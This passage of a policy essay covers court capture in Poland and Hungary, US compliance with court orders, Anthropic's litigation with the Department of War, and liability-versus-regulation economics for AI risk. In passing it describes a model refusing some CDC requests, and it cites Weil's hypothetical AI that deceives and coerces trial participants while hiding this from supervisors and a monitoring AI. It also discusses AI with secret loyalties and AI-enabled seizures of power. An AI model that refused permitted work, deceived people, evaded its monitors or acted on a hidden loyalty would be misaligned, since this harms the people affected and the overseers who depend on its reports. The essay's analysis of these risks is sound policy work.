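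Most of the rest needed the president's signature. Duda sent bills on the judicial council and the Constitutional Tribunal to the Tribunal itself, whose membership was in question. Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded him in August 2025 with the support of Law and Justice, can also veto bills, and Tusk's coalition lacks the three-fifths majority to override him. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court. By then Tusk's government had stopped printing the Tribunal's rulings in the official journal, as its predecessor had done in 2016 for different reasons, and a future government could cite either precedent.

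Repair has also become harder over time. Roughly 3,000 judges owe their appointment or promotion to the politically chosen council. They have granted divorces, settled debts and sent people to prison, and cancelling all their appointments could put those judgments in doubt.

Hungary has moved much faster. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, defeated Fidesz on 12 April 2026 and won a two-thirds majority, so it could amend the constitution as easily as Fidesz had. On 22 June it published an amendment, Hungary's seventeenth since 2011, and gave the public five days to comment. The amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, who was elected by a Fidesz majority in 2024 and refused to resign. It also set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which was the age of the court's president, Péter Polt, who had been chief prosecutor for most of Orbán's rule.

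Groups that had opposed Orbán's changes to the courts objected to Magyar's draft amendment. Human Rights Watch accepted that the new government had a mandate to undo the stacking of state institutions, but criticised the lack of due process and compared the age limit to Fidesz's own in 2011. Two Hungarian rights groups also criticised the draft (Reuters, 2026, *Hungary rights groups criticise legislation to oust president*). Magyar still formally proposed the amendment in early July (Nerozzi, 2026, *Magyar continues 'Operation Purgatory' purges with amendment to oust president*). Later that month parliament elected its first Constitutional Court judge under Magyar, through a fast-track procedure that also drew criticism (Kauno diena, *Nepaisydami kritikos, Vengrijos įstatymų leidėjai greitai užpildė laisvą teisėjo vietą*). *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski,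 2026) called the dismissal of Sulyok and Polt perilous but necessary. In September many Hungarians broadly supported Magyar's course, while analysts warned of a backlash (Hanson, 2026, *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?*).

Magyar did face an obstacle, because the Constitutional Court, headed by Polt, would have conducted any impeachment of the president under the existing constitution. Even so, five days is very little time to consult on a constitutional amendment, and a party that had just won two-thirds of the seats could have taken longer. The amendment also leaves in place the weakness that Fidesz exploited, because the next party to win two-thirds can change the retirement age again. Magyar's government has promised wider consultation on a new constitution, which could remove that weakness.

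### Compliance in the United States

American courts have kept their independence, so the problem there is whether officials obey them. Several people have tried to count how often officials disobey, and each has counted something different.

In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reviewed 337 lawsuits against the second Trump administration. Judges had ruled against the government in 165 of them, and in 57 of those, about a third, plaintiffs or judges accused it of defying or frustrating the court. Few of these accusations had led to a formal finding. The 57 cases include accusations of conduct short of open refusal, such as withholding information or complying slowly.

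In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, published a list of 96 orders that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had violated in 74 cases since the start of that month. Judges in his district had compiled it hurriedly from their own cases, and Schiltz expected it to contain errors and omissions. The following month the Justice Department reviewed 547 immigration detention cases in New Jersey on a judge's instructions and admitted that the government had violated more than fifty orders in about ten weeks. The department called the violations unintentional. Because the New Jersey review covered a known number of cases, it gives a rate of roughly one violation for every ten.

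All three counts probably overstate how often the government as a whole disobeys courts. The *Post* looked at contested policies, and the Minnesota and New Jersey figures come from mass immigration arrests, where agents were moving people between jails faster than lawyers could file papers. But disobedience caused by disorder may harm a detainee about as much as deliberate defiance. If a judge forbids a transfer and agents fly the man to Texas that evening, he loses access to his lawyer either way. Delay can have similar effects. On 10 April 2025 the Supreme Court told the government to facilitate the release of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom officials had wrongly deported to El Salvador. He returned on 6 June to face criminal charges.

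The Supreme Court has also limited what a judge can order. *Trump v. CASA*, decided by six votes to three in June 2025, arose from the president's order restricting birthright citizenship, which several judges had blocked nationwide. The majority held that nationwide injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress gave the federal courts, and that an injunction should go no further than needed to give the people who sued complete relief. Supporters of the ruling say that one judge among several hundred should not be able to halt a national policy, especially when challengers can choose where to file.

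After the ruling, people can still seek broad relief through class actions. Within two weeks, a judge in New Hampshire had blocked the citizenship order again for a nationwide class of children. The Court also did not decide whether judges can set aside an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on challenges to federal agencies. *CASA* has therefore made broad relief slower and less certain, but has not ended it. Where neither route works, the government can lose to one claimant and continue the policy against everyone else, much as Australia did with Robodebt.

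### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 two federal courts came to opposite conclusions in a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under contract terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used the models and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

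In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to make it provide its services.

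Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Some agencies cut off access within hours. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. He acted under two statutes. Anthropic could challenge the designation under one of them in an ordinary federal court, but the other, a 2018 act, sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed a case in each court on 9 March.

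Seventeen days later, on 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and it obeyed the injunction for the next five months. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and denied it due process. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo dated after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The day after the formal designation, the memo's author emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not impose sweeping penalties on a critic.

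The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", but her two colleagues doubted that they could second-guess him, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

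Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) summarises the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas thought it reasonable to fear that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, and he rejected the claim of retaliation. Lin had found that Anthropic could not switch off or alter a model once the military had it. That finding addresses the fear of sabotage better than the fear that the model itself might refuse a task. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this and supplied the military with different models.

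Civil liberties groups supported the company in both courts. The American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief in Washington with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in California. The only outside brief supporting the government in Washington came from the America First Policy Institute, which argues that a company should not profit from a place in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. Rights advocates might share some of that unease about unelected executives, but this was a clear case of a government punishing a critic.

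Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. The government's appeal against the March injunction was unresolved in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

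This was quick for litigation. Anthropic got an injunction in 17 days and a final ruling from Lin in under six months, while Robert Williams waited more than three years for his settlement with Detroit. But Anthropic could afford two lawsuits at once, and it still lost business in the first month. The technology also moved faster than either court. Anthropic announced a newer model, Mythos, in April, and by Lin's final ruling several agencies were discussing how to use it.

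The two outcomes also show how much such cases depend on deference, the weight that judges give to officials' judgement. Both courts said that national security calls for deference, but Lin still examined whether the stated reasons were genuine and found they were not. The D.C. Circuit majority mainly asked whether Hegseth's assessment of the risk was reasonable. A government that wants to remove a restraint on its use of AI can nearly always describe the restraint as a military risk, so the D.C. Circuit's approach would leave courts little to review in such cases.

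Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The limits at issue were terms in one company's contract, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Even if Anthropic won completely, the ruling would protect it from punishment but would not protect anyone from surveillance that uses a competitor's model. The people the limits were meant to protect were not parties to the case, and after *Clapper* they would have struggled to bring their own.

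### What past reversals can show

Governing parties took about three years in Hungary and a little over two in Poland to gain control of the constitutional court and change the rules for other judges. Repair has taken much longer. Fidesz governed for 16 years, and Poland's courts are still in dispute more than a decade after Duda refused to swear in the five judges. Winning in court did not restore what people like Baka had lost. But neither party made its control of the courts permanent, and Nord and colleagues' figures suggest that reversal has been about as common as failure.

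All of those reversals happened while rulers still depended on people. Orbán had to leave office after officials counted the votes, and Law and Justice faced judges who kept applying European rulings at the risk of their careers. When courts prevailed against the Trump administration, civil servants restored the contracts and jailers released detainees, sometimes late. If AI replaced enough of these people, the historical rates would probably be too optimistic.

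History cannot show how much too optimistic these cases are. Some of the pressure that worked, such as the EU's deductions from Poland's funding, did not depend on a government's own staff, and it could still work on an AI-run government that needed foreign money. Neither Fidesz nor Law and Justice had an army that would have fought to keep it in office, and neither is known to have tried to raise one. Their record is good evidence about politicians who capture courts by legal means, but much weaker evidence about rulers who could keep power by force without anyone's consent, since no such ruler has yet existed.

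## When prevention does better than liability

No past recovery shows what courts could do against a ruler who needed no human help, and waiting to find out might leave no courts, which is a reason to act earlier. But officials who act early may be wrong about the danger, and safety rules burden careful people as well as careless ones. Economists who study law have spent decades comparing early prevention with lawsuits after the harm, mostly for ordinary hazards such as explosions and pollution. Their work shows when the threat of a lawsuit stops making people careful, and it needs only a small extension to cover someone who could disable the courts.

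### Shavell's four tests

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares two ways of controlling risk. Under liability, whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to take care. Under regulation, the state sets safety requirements that apply whether or not anyone has suffered harm. Shavell asks which method serves society better in economic terms, so his analysis leaves out much of what rights advocates value in a lawsuit, such as an apology or a public finding of wrongdoing. He uses four tests:

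- Who knows more about the risk? A company usually understands its own activity better than an official does. Liability makes use of that knowledge, because the company chooses its own precautions and pays for the results. Regulation does better where the state knows more, for instance because it has paid for research that no single firm would fund.
- Can the injurer pay? A threat to take more than someone owns is no stronger than a threat to take everything they own.
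- Might the injurer escape a lawsuit? Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to make suing worthwhile. A regulator can act without them.
- What does each method cost to run? Liability costs almost nothing until someone suffers harm, while inspectors have to visit safe factories as well as dangerous ones. But lawsuits are expensive once they start. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the system uses up a dollar or more in legal costs and people's time for every dollar that a victim receives.

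Knowledge and administrative costs usually favour liability, while inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit favour regulation. Shavell thought that existing law broadly followed this pattern. In a typical *tort*, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, the injurer is identifiable and can probably pay, and the law relies mainly on liability. The law heavily regulates pollution, which can make thousands of people ill years later.

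Robert Williams's case suits liability fairly well, because Detroit could pay and he knew who had arrested him. Liability is weaker when other people arrested this way may never find out about the software, since the police could then escape a lawsuit.

The tests need not produce a single winner. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) describes a firm that decides how much to spend on care, *x*. Society would want it to minimise

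x + p(x) × h

where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of care and *h* is the harm. A firm that faces only liability will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)

where *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is what the firm owns. If *q* is less than 1, or *y* is less than *h*, the firm ignores part of the harm and takes too little care.

The regulator in the model has a different problem, because it cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones and has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard suits a firm of average danger, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little.

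Shavell finds that using both liability and regulation is usually best. The state can then often set a lower standard than it would under regulation alone, because the threat of liability pushes the more dangerous firms to exceed it. Liability would be enough by itself if every victim would sue and every firm could pay in full. When lawsuits are very unlikely or firms have very little to lose, liability adds nothing and the state must rely on regulation alone.

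Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, add another argument for setting rules in advance. Because courts make mistakes, firms cannot predict what a lawsuit will cost them, and some will give up useful activities. A safety standard can reduce this uncertainty if compliance lowers the penalty or, in some situations, rules out liability. Frontier developers might therefore prefer clear rules to unpredictable verdicts.

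### When a firm cannot pay for the harm

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear power plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of harm, but the company can lose only what it owns. It may therefore build a plant that is not worth the risk to society and then spend too little on safety.

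Much larger companies can have the same problem. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI developer is worth $20 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $300 million would cut that chance to 0.5%.

| Millions of dollars | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 1,000 | 500 |
| Cost of the precaution | 0 | 300 |
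| Total cost to society | 1,000 | 800 |
| Developer's expected liability | 200 | 100 |
| Total cost to the developer | 200 | 400 |

A $300 million precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $100 million, so the developer skips it. Its managers may fully understand the risk and still make this choice, because it is better for their shareholders.

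The table assumes *strict liability*, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under that rule, the developer would buy the precaution only if the company were worth at least $60 billion. Shavell shows that a *negligence* rule, under which a firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care, gives a stronger incentive. If courts counted this precaution as reasonable care, the developer could avoid all liability by taking it. A company worth $30 billion would then buy the precaution, but one worth $20 billion still would not.

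The possibility of escaping a lawsuit has a similar effect. A developer worth $100 billion could pay for all the harm, but if it thought victims had only a 50% chance of bringing a claim, it would expect the precaution to save it $250 million, so it too would skip the precaution.

This problem is more serious for some companies than for others. Google's parent, Alphabet, is worth well over a trillion dollars and could probably survive a judgment of $100 billion, but a severe pandemic would cost more than any company owns. Market value also overstates what victims could collect, because much of it is expected profit that a disaster might wipe out.

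Shavell considers compulsory insurance as one solution. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it, so an insured developer would gain by spending the $300 million. But this works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and a fully insured developer has no financial reason to be careful. Few developers in this position would buy full cover voluntarily, because four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses they could otherwise escape through bankruptcy.

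The state could also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. This would exclude firms that can afford the expected harm but not the worst case. In AI, it would favour the largest companies and might concentrate power further. Alternatively, the state could make parent companies liable or threaten managers with prison. The EU's new liability rules make some claims easier to prove, but they don't increase what a bankrupt firm can pay.

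Direct regulation depends on the regulator's knowledge rather than the firm's wealth. Another problem, Shavell notes, is that a firm that follows every safety rule still does not pay for the remaining risk. It may therefore build a plant or a model that society would be better off without.

### When success removes the court

Unlike a bankrupt company, someone who seizes control of a state may not have to answer to a court. Nearly every country has severe penalties for attempting this, but its courts can usually impose them only when the attempt fails.

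Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *s* and that success is worth *G* to the person behind it. If the attempt fails, the law imposes a punishment that this person regards as a loss of *F*. The attempt is then worth *sG* − (1 − *s*)*F* on average. To deter someone who weighs the odds in this way, the punishment has to bring that value down to zero or below, which means that

F ≥ sG / (1 − s)

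| Chance of success | Punishment needed to deter the attempt |
|---|---|
| 20% | A quarter of the gain |
| 50% | Equal to the gain |
| 80% | 4 times the gain |
| 95% | 19 times the gain |

These chances are illustrative. For comparison, the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne found that about half of the coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. That rate is a poor guide to a typical malcontent's odds, since people tend to attempt coups when they expect to win.

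Legislators can increase the punishment only up to a point. If the worst lawful sentence is as bad for a plotter as success would be good, it will deter only attempts with less than a 50% chance of success. Harsh sentences can also backfire once an attempt has begun, because they give the plotters more reason to keep fighting. If AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part, it would raise the chance of success, perhaps so much that no lawful sentence would be a deterrent.

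A structural safeguard can lower a plot's chance of success. Suppose a rule against one person directing too many military AI systems cut that chance from 80% to 40%. If plotters are punished only when they fail, the punishment needed to deter them would drop from four times the gain to two-thirds of it. A safeguard can therefore be useful even if a determined plotter could still get past it, because it may make failure likely enough for ordinary criminal law to deter the attempt.

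The formula assumes that plotters calculate, and some do not. It also assumes that a plotter loses nothing by holding back. A president who expects to go to prison after leaving office has more reason to gamble, so deterring him would take an even harsher threat. The formula also does not fit a gradual loss of human influence, in which nobody makes an attempt that a court could punish.

Two of Shavell's tests count heavily against relying on liability to prevent a seizure of power. If the seizure succeeded, victims could neither sue effectively nor make the wrongdoer pay. Liability keeps its usual advantages in knowledge and running costs, since developers and officials know more than an outside regulator about what their systems can do, and there are no trial costs until there is a case. But these advantages have little value if the people most likely to succeed in seizing power expect to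 pay nothing.

### The value of waiting

The calculations so far take the probabilities as known. People often know very little about a new technology at first and learn more later, which can be a reason to delay a decision they could not reverse.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in work published the same year, showed why it can be worth delaying an irreversible decision. A government that leaves a valley wild can still dam it later, but it cannot restore the valley once it is flooded. If the government may soon learn what the valley is worth, it should therefore count the ability to choose later as a benefit of waiting. This benefit is called option value, or often quasi-option value in environmental economics. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible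 commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares it with a similar idea in the theory of business investment, where a firm has a reason to delay building a specialised factory that it could never resell.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to give AI control over part of its armed forces. In invented units, going ahead brings a benefit of 30 but carries a 10% chance of an irreversible loss of 200. On average that is worth 30 − 20 = 10, so a simple comparison of gains and losses would favour going ahead. Now suppose that waiting a year means losing 3, and that research during the year will show for certain whether the danger is real. There is a 90% chance that the system turns out to be safe, in which case the government goes ahead and gains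 30. Otherwise it cancels the plan and loses nothing more. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 30 − 3 = 24 on average.

The government does not have to be risk-averse to prefer 24 to 10, since both figures are averages. If it waited a year and learned nothing, the plan would be worth only 7, so the information gained by waiting is worth 17.

Real research is less reliable than this. If it revealed only half of the dangerous cases, waiting would be worth 15.5. If it revealed fewer than about 18%, the government would do better to go ahead at once. METR doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of misalignment, which is also a reason to doubt how much a delay would achieve unless the methods improve in the meantime.

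Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher also assume the information arrives whether or not anyone goes ahead with the project. Some knowledge about AI does arrive this way, because researchers can study one system while a government holds off using another. But some faults appear only when people use a system for real work. If using it were the only way to learn, the government would learn nothing from a year of waiting, and a small, reversible trial would make more sense than a ban.

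The case for waiting also depends on the quality of redress, and it is stronger when the danger would disable remedies. If later courts could repair most of the damage and reduce the loss from 200 to 40, going ahead at once would be worth 26 and waiting would still be worth 24, so good remedies can remove the case for delay.

### Precautions that create their own risks

Someone must have the power to make everyone wait, and they might abuse it. Suppose that abuse would be irreversible and would also cause a loss of 200. If the chance of it were 5%, waiting would be worth 14, which is still better than going ahead. At 7% the two choices would be equal, and above that waiting would be worse. If the research could reveal only half of the dangerous cases, the 7% limit would fall to 2.75%.

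Nobody can estimate the chance of abuse that precisely, so this arithmetic is not enough to decide whether a real safeguard is worth having. It does show that a small chance of abuse can cancel the benefit of a delay, and that supporters of a safeguard must count the irreversible harm it might cause as well as the irreversible harm it might prevent.

Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection to the *precautionary principle*, the idea that governments should act against serious risks before anyone has proved them. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a strong version of the principle would forbid every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk. A drug regulator that demands more tests protects some patients from side effects, but others may die waiting for the drug. Sunstein thinks people miss such conflicts because they focus on some risks and neglect others. One of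 his examples is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the US government defended partly as a precaution.

Sunstein still favours some precautions. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he uses option value to argue that societies should pay extra to avoid irreversible harm while they learn more. When nobody can assign probabilities to a catastrophe, he thinks it can be reasonable to guard against the worst case. But he limits how much they should pay and points out that a precaution may be irreversible too. A company that buys equipment to cut its emissions, for example, cannot get all its money back if the danger turns out to be small.

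His argument makes some safeguards much easier to justify than others. A ban on police use of face recognition has almost no chance of being abused irreversibly, though it may let some criminals escape. An agency that could stop any company from training an AI model would need stronger evidence to justify it and more people able to overrule it.

### The dispute over AI and tort law

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability can deal even with catastrophic AI risk if legislators or courts change the rules. He accepts that no court could enforce damages for a disaster that bankrupted the developer or destroyed the legal system. He would instead make developers pay for that risk after a *near miss*, a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse. They would pay punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

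Weil imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and it hides this from its human supervisors and from the AI that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives a further $20 million.

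US law would not allow this award today. Courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil concedes that either would be hard to prove in most AI cases. His example also sets the punitive damages at 200 times the compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy due process.

Weil was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that regulation should lead. They still see strengths in tort law. It already requires developers to take reasonable care. Courts can judge each case on its facts, while regulators may struggle to keep their rules up to date. An industry would also find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Finally, liability can push companies to do more than the rules require.

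Liability probably could not be the main safeguard against harm from AI. A victim of online theft may never discover that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. Election interference causes no injury or property damage of the kind that courts usually compensate. Cases can take years or decades, and most settle before they produce a ruling that would guide other companies. Victims who win cannot collect more than the company has. Fear of liability may also discourage companies from investigating their own models, in case the results later help a plaintiff.

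Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry about overconfidence. If ten companies had equally dangerous models and nine judged the danger correctly, the threat of damages might stop those nine, but the tenth, which wrongly thought its model was safe, would release it anyway. A rule that applied to all ten would not depend on each company's opinion of its own product.

Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risks as juries, but earlier and with less evidence, since a jury can learn from how a particular system failed. He also expects strict liability to encourage research into new safety methods, whereas regulators are better at enforcing existing ones. He would deal with overconfident companies by requiring insurance that increased with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither afford a policy nor find enough capital to insure itself could not release the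 model. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation, and it would give insurers some of the power of a licensing agency.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) adds that people disagree profoundly about how dangerous AI is, which makes it hard to agree on rules. He argues that liability doesn't require this agreement, because a company pays only for harm that has occurred. He helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make a model's developer liable if its system did something that would be a tort if a human did it. The developer would be liable only if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. For example, a user might ask an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent might steal people's identities. Weil says the victims would currently have to identify a specific precaution that the developer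 had failed to take.

Weil's argument is strong for harms like this, which are common enough to produce lawsuits and small enough for companies to pay for. It is weaker for catastrophes, mainly because, as Weil himself points out, his plan needs near misses. In the drug trial, a $2 billion award covers the whole expected cost of the catastrophe only if every such use of AI leads to a successful claim. Shavell's rule for wrongdoers who sometimes escape liability is to divide the damages by the chance that they have to pay. If one use in ten led to a successful claim, the award would have to be $20 billion, and if one in a hundred did, $200 billion. As near misses become rarer, the required award grows until the company can't pay it.

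The plan is especially poorly suited to entrenchment because a near miss might never be discovered. An AI system with a secret loyalty would have a strong reason to behave well until acting on that loyalty was useful. A company might also have broken no law and injured no one before it used its advantage to take power, so nobody could have sued it beforehand. Failed coups do lead to trials, but those trials don't penalize people whose coups succeed.

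Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore have the better argument on entrenchment. Their main point about very large harms is that a company's resources limit what it can pay. After entrenchment, a court might also be unable to make the company pay anything. Insurance would not solve this, because no insurer could compensate people for the loss of their courts, and a ruler who controlled the state could cancel the policy. So some limits would have to be in place before anyone could sue.

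Not every regulator could prevent lock-in. Weil points out that tort law starts to fail if a government nationalises advanced AI, as does most regulation. An agency that answers to the president may restrain a company but is unlikely to restrain the president. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that many courts are harder to influence than one agency, which favours liability here because someone who wanted to escape control could capture the agency first. If the government is the danger, prevention has to include limits on the government that people outside its control can enforce while it still depends on others' cooperation.

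## Preventive duties and orders already found in rights law

Rights law has long included ways to restrain officials before anyone suffers harm, and some of these came out of lawsuits. In November 1762 royal messengers entered the London house of John Entick, a writer, searched it for four hours and took away his papers. They had a warrant from a minister, but no judge had approved it. Entick sued them and won £300. American colonists had a similar grievance against customs officers, whose writs of assistance let them search almost any building for smuggled goods. Under the Fourth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1791, officials must show probable cause, support it under oath, and describe the place to search and the things to seize before they get a warrant.

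A judge who refuses a warrant protects someone who may never learn that the police wanted to search their home. But this protection depends on the police applying honestly and obeying a refusal. Robert Dillon's lawyers say the judge in his case did not get an honest application.

The separation of powers applies even when nobody has gone to court. James Madison wrote in the *Federalist Papers* that gathering legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", even if voters had chosen the people who held it. On this view the concentration itself is the danger, so it should be prevented before anyone abuses it. Courts have sometimes enforced the division quickly. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and less than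 eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that the president had no power to do this without Congress. Truman returned the mills the same day. Forethought's proposed limit on how many military AI systems one person may direct applies Madison's idea to a new kind of power.

### The injunction and the test of irreparable harm

English courts have also long granted injunctions against harm that a claimant has good reason to fear, known as *quia timet* ("because he fears") injunctions. In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer worried that a heap of chemical waste upstream would eventually poison the river he used. The judge required proof of imminent danger and very substantial damage. He dismissed the claim because the harm was years away and someone might find a way to prevent it, but left the manufacturer free to sue again.

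The leading American case is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). An environmental group wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California, because the noise can injure whales and dolphins. The Supreme Court held that anyone who wants a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is still going on, must show four things:

- They are likely to win the case.
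- They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardship between the two sides favours them.
- The order is in the public interest.

The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court said was too lenient. It also thought the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the animals in any case. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that judges had traditionally used a sliding scale and had sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the rest of the case was very strong.

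Rights claimants can often show that a harm is irreparable. The Supreme Court said in 1976 that losing First Amendment freedoms even for a short time counts as irreparable injury. Showing that the harm is likely is more difficult, especially for a rare catastrophe. Suppose lawyers could prove that a military contract created a 5% chance of a president permanently escaping control by the courts. That outcome would be far worse than the harms injunctions usually prevent. But it would not be "likely", so under *Winter* the claim would fail before the judge weighed its severity. An economist comparing expected losses could easily favor granting the injunction.

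The rule makes sense because a preliminary injunction stops people from doing something a court has not yet found unlawful. But it means the ordinary injunction works best against dangers that are close and fairly certain.

### Secret surveillance in the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights normally hears only from victims of a violation, but it relaxed this rule for secret surveillance because people whose phones are secretly tapped cannot prove it. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a 1968 law that let the authorities open mail and listen to calls, in some cases without ever telling the person under surveillance. The court agreed to hear them, reasoning that the state could otherwise in effect cancel the right to privacy by keeping its violations secret. It held that people could, under certain conditions, claim to be victims because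 the law existed.

The lawyers then lost because the court thought the German system had adequate safeguards, including an independent commission that reviewed surveillance orders. But the judges warned that such laws risked "undermining or even destroying democracy on the ground of defending it". Researchers on lock-in have a similar fear.

The court clarified who can bring such a case in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Zakharov, who ran a publishing company, complained that Russian law made mobile phone operators install equipment that gave the security service direct access to calls. Agents needed a judge's permission to listen, but did not have to show it to the operator. Russian courts had rejected his claim because he could not prove that anyone had intercepted his calls. The European Court first asks whether the law could affect the applicant, for example because it covers every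 phone user. If the country offers effective remedies, applicants must also show that something about their own situation puts them at risk. Otherwise, the threat of surveillance is enough. Russia's remedies were ineffective because they required proof of interception, which people had no way to obtain.

This approach makes it easier to sue where domestic remedies are worst. American law did the opposite in *Clapper*, where secrecy defeated the plaintiffs.

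*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) applied the court's approach to the bulk interception that Edward Snowden had revealed. The judges allowed the practice but required prior approval by a body independent of the government, supervision during the interception, and independent review afterwards. They found that Britain had violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister had approved the warrants. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque thought the ruling far too permissive and wrote that it had opened the gates to an electronic "Big Brother" in Europe.

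These cases show that judges can examine a power before anyone proves its misuse. The same reasoning could help someone challenge a law that lets a government use secret AI systems against its own population. It would not help much against a secret loyalty a developer built into a model, because there would be no law to examine. The rulings also depend on governments to carry them out. In the month of the Zakharov judgment, Russia adopted a law allowing its Constitutional Court to declare European rulings unenforceable, and it ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022.

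### The German climate decision

In March 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further and held that a law could violate people's rights now by forcing severe restrictions on them later. The case is named after Luisa Neubauer, a climate activist who challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 along with several others, most of them young. The Act required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from their 1990 level by 2030 and set yearly limits until then, but it contained hardly any rules for later years.

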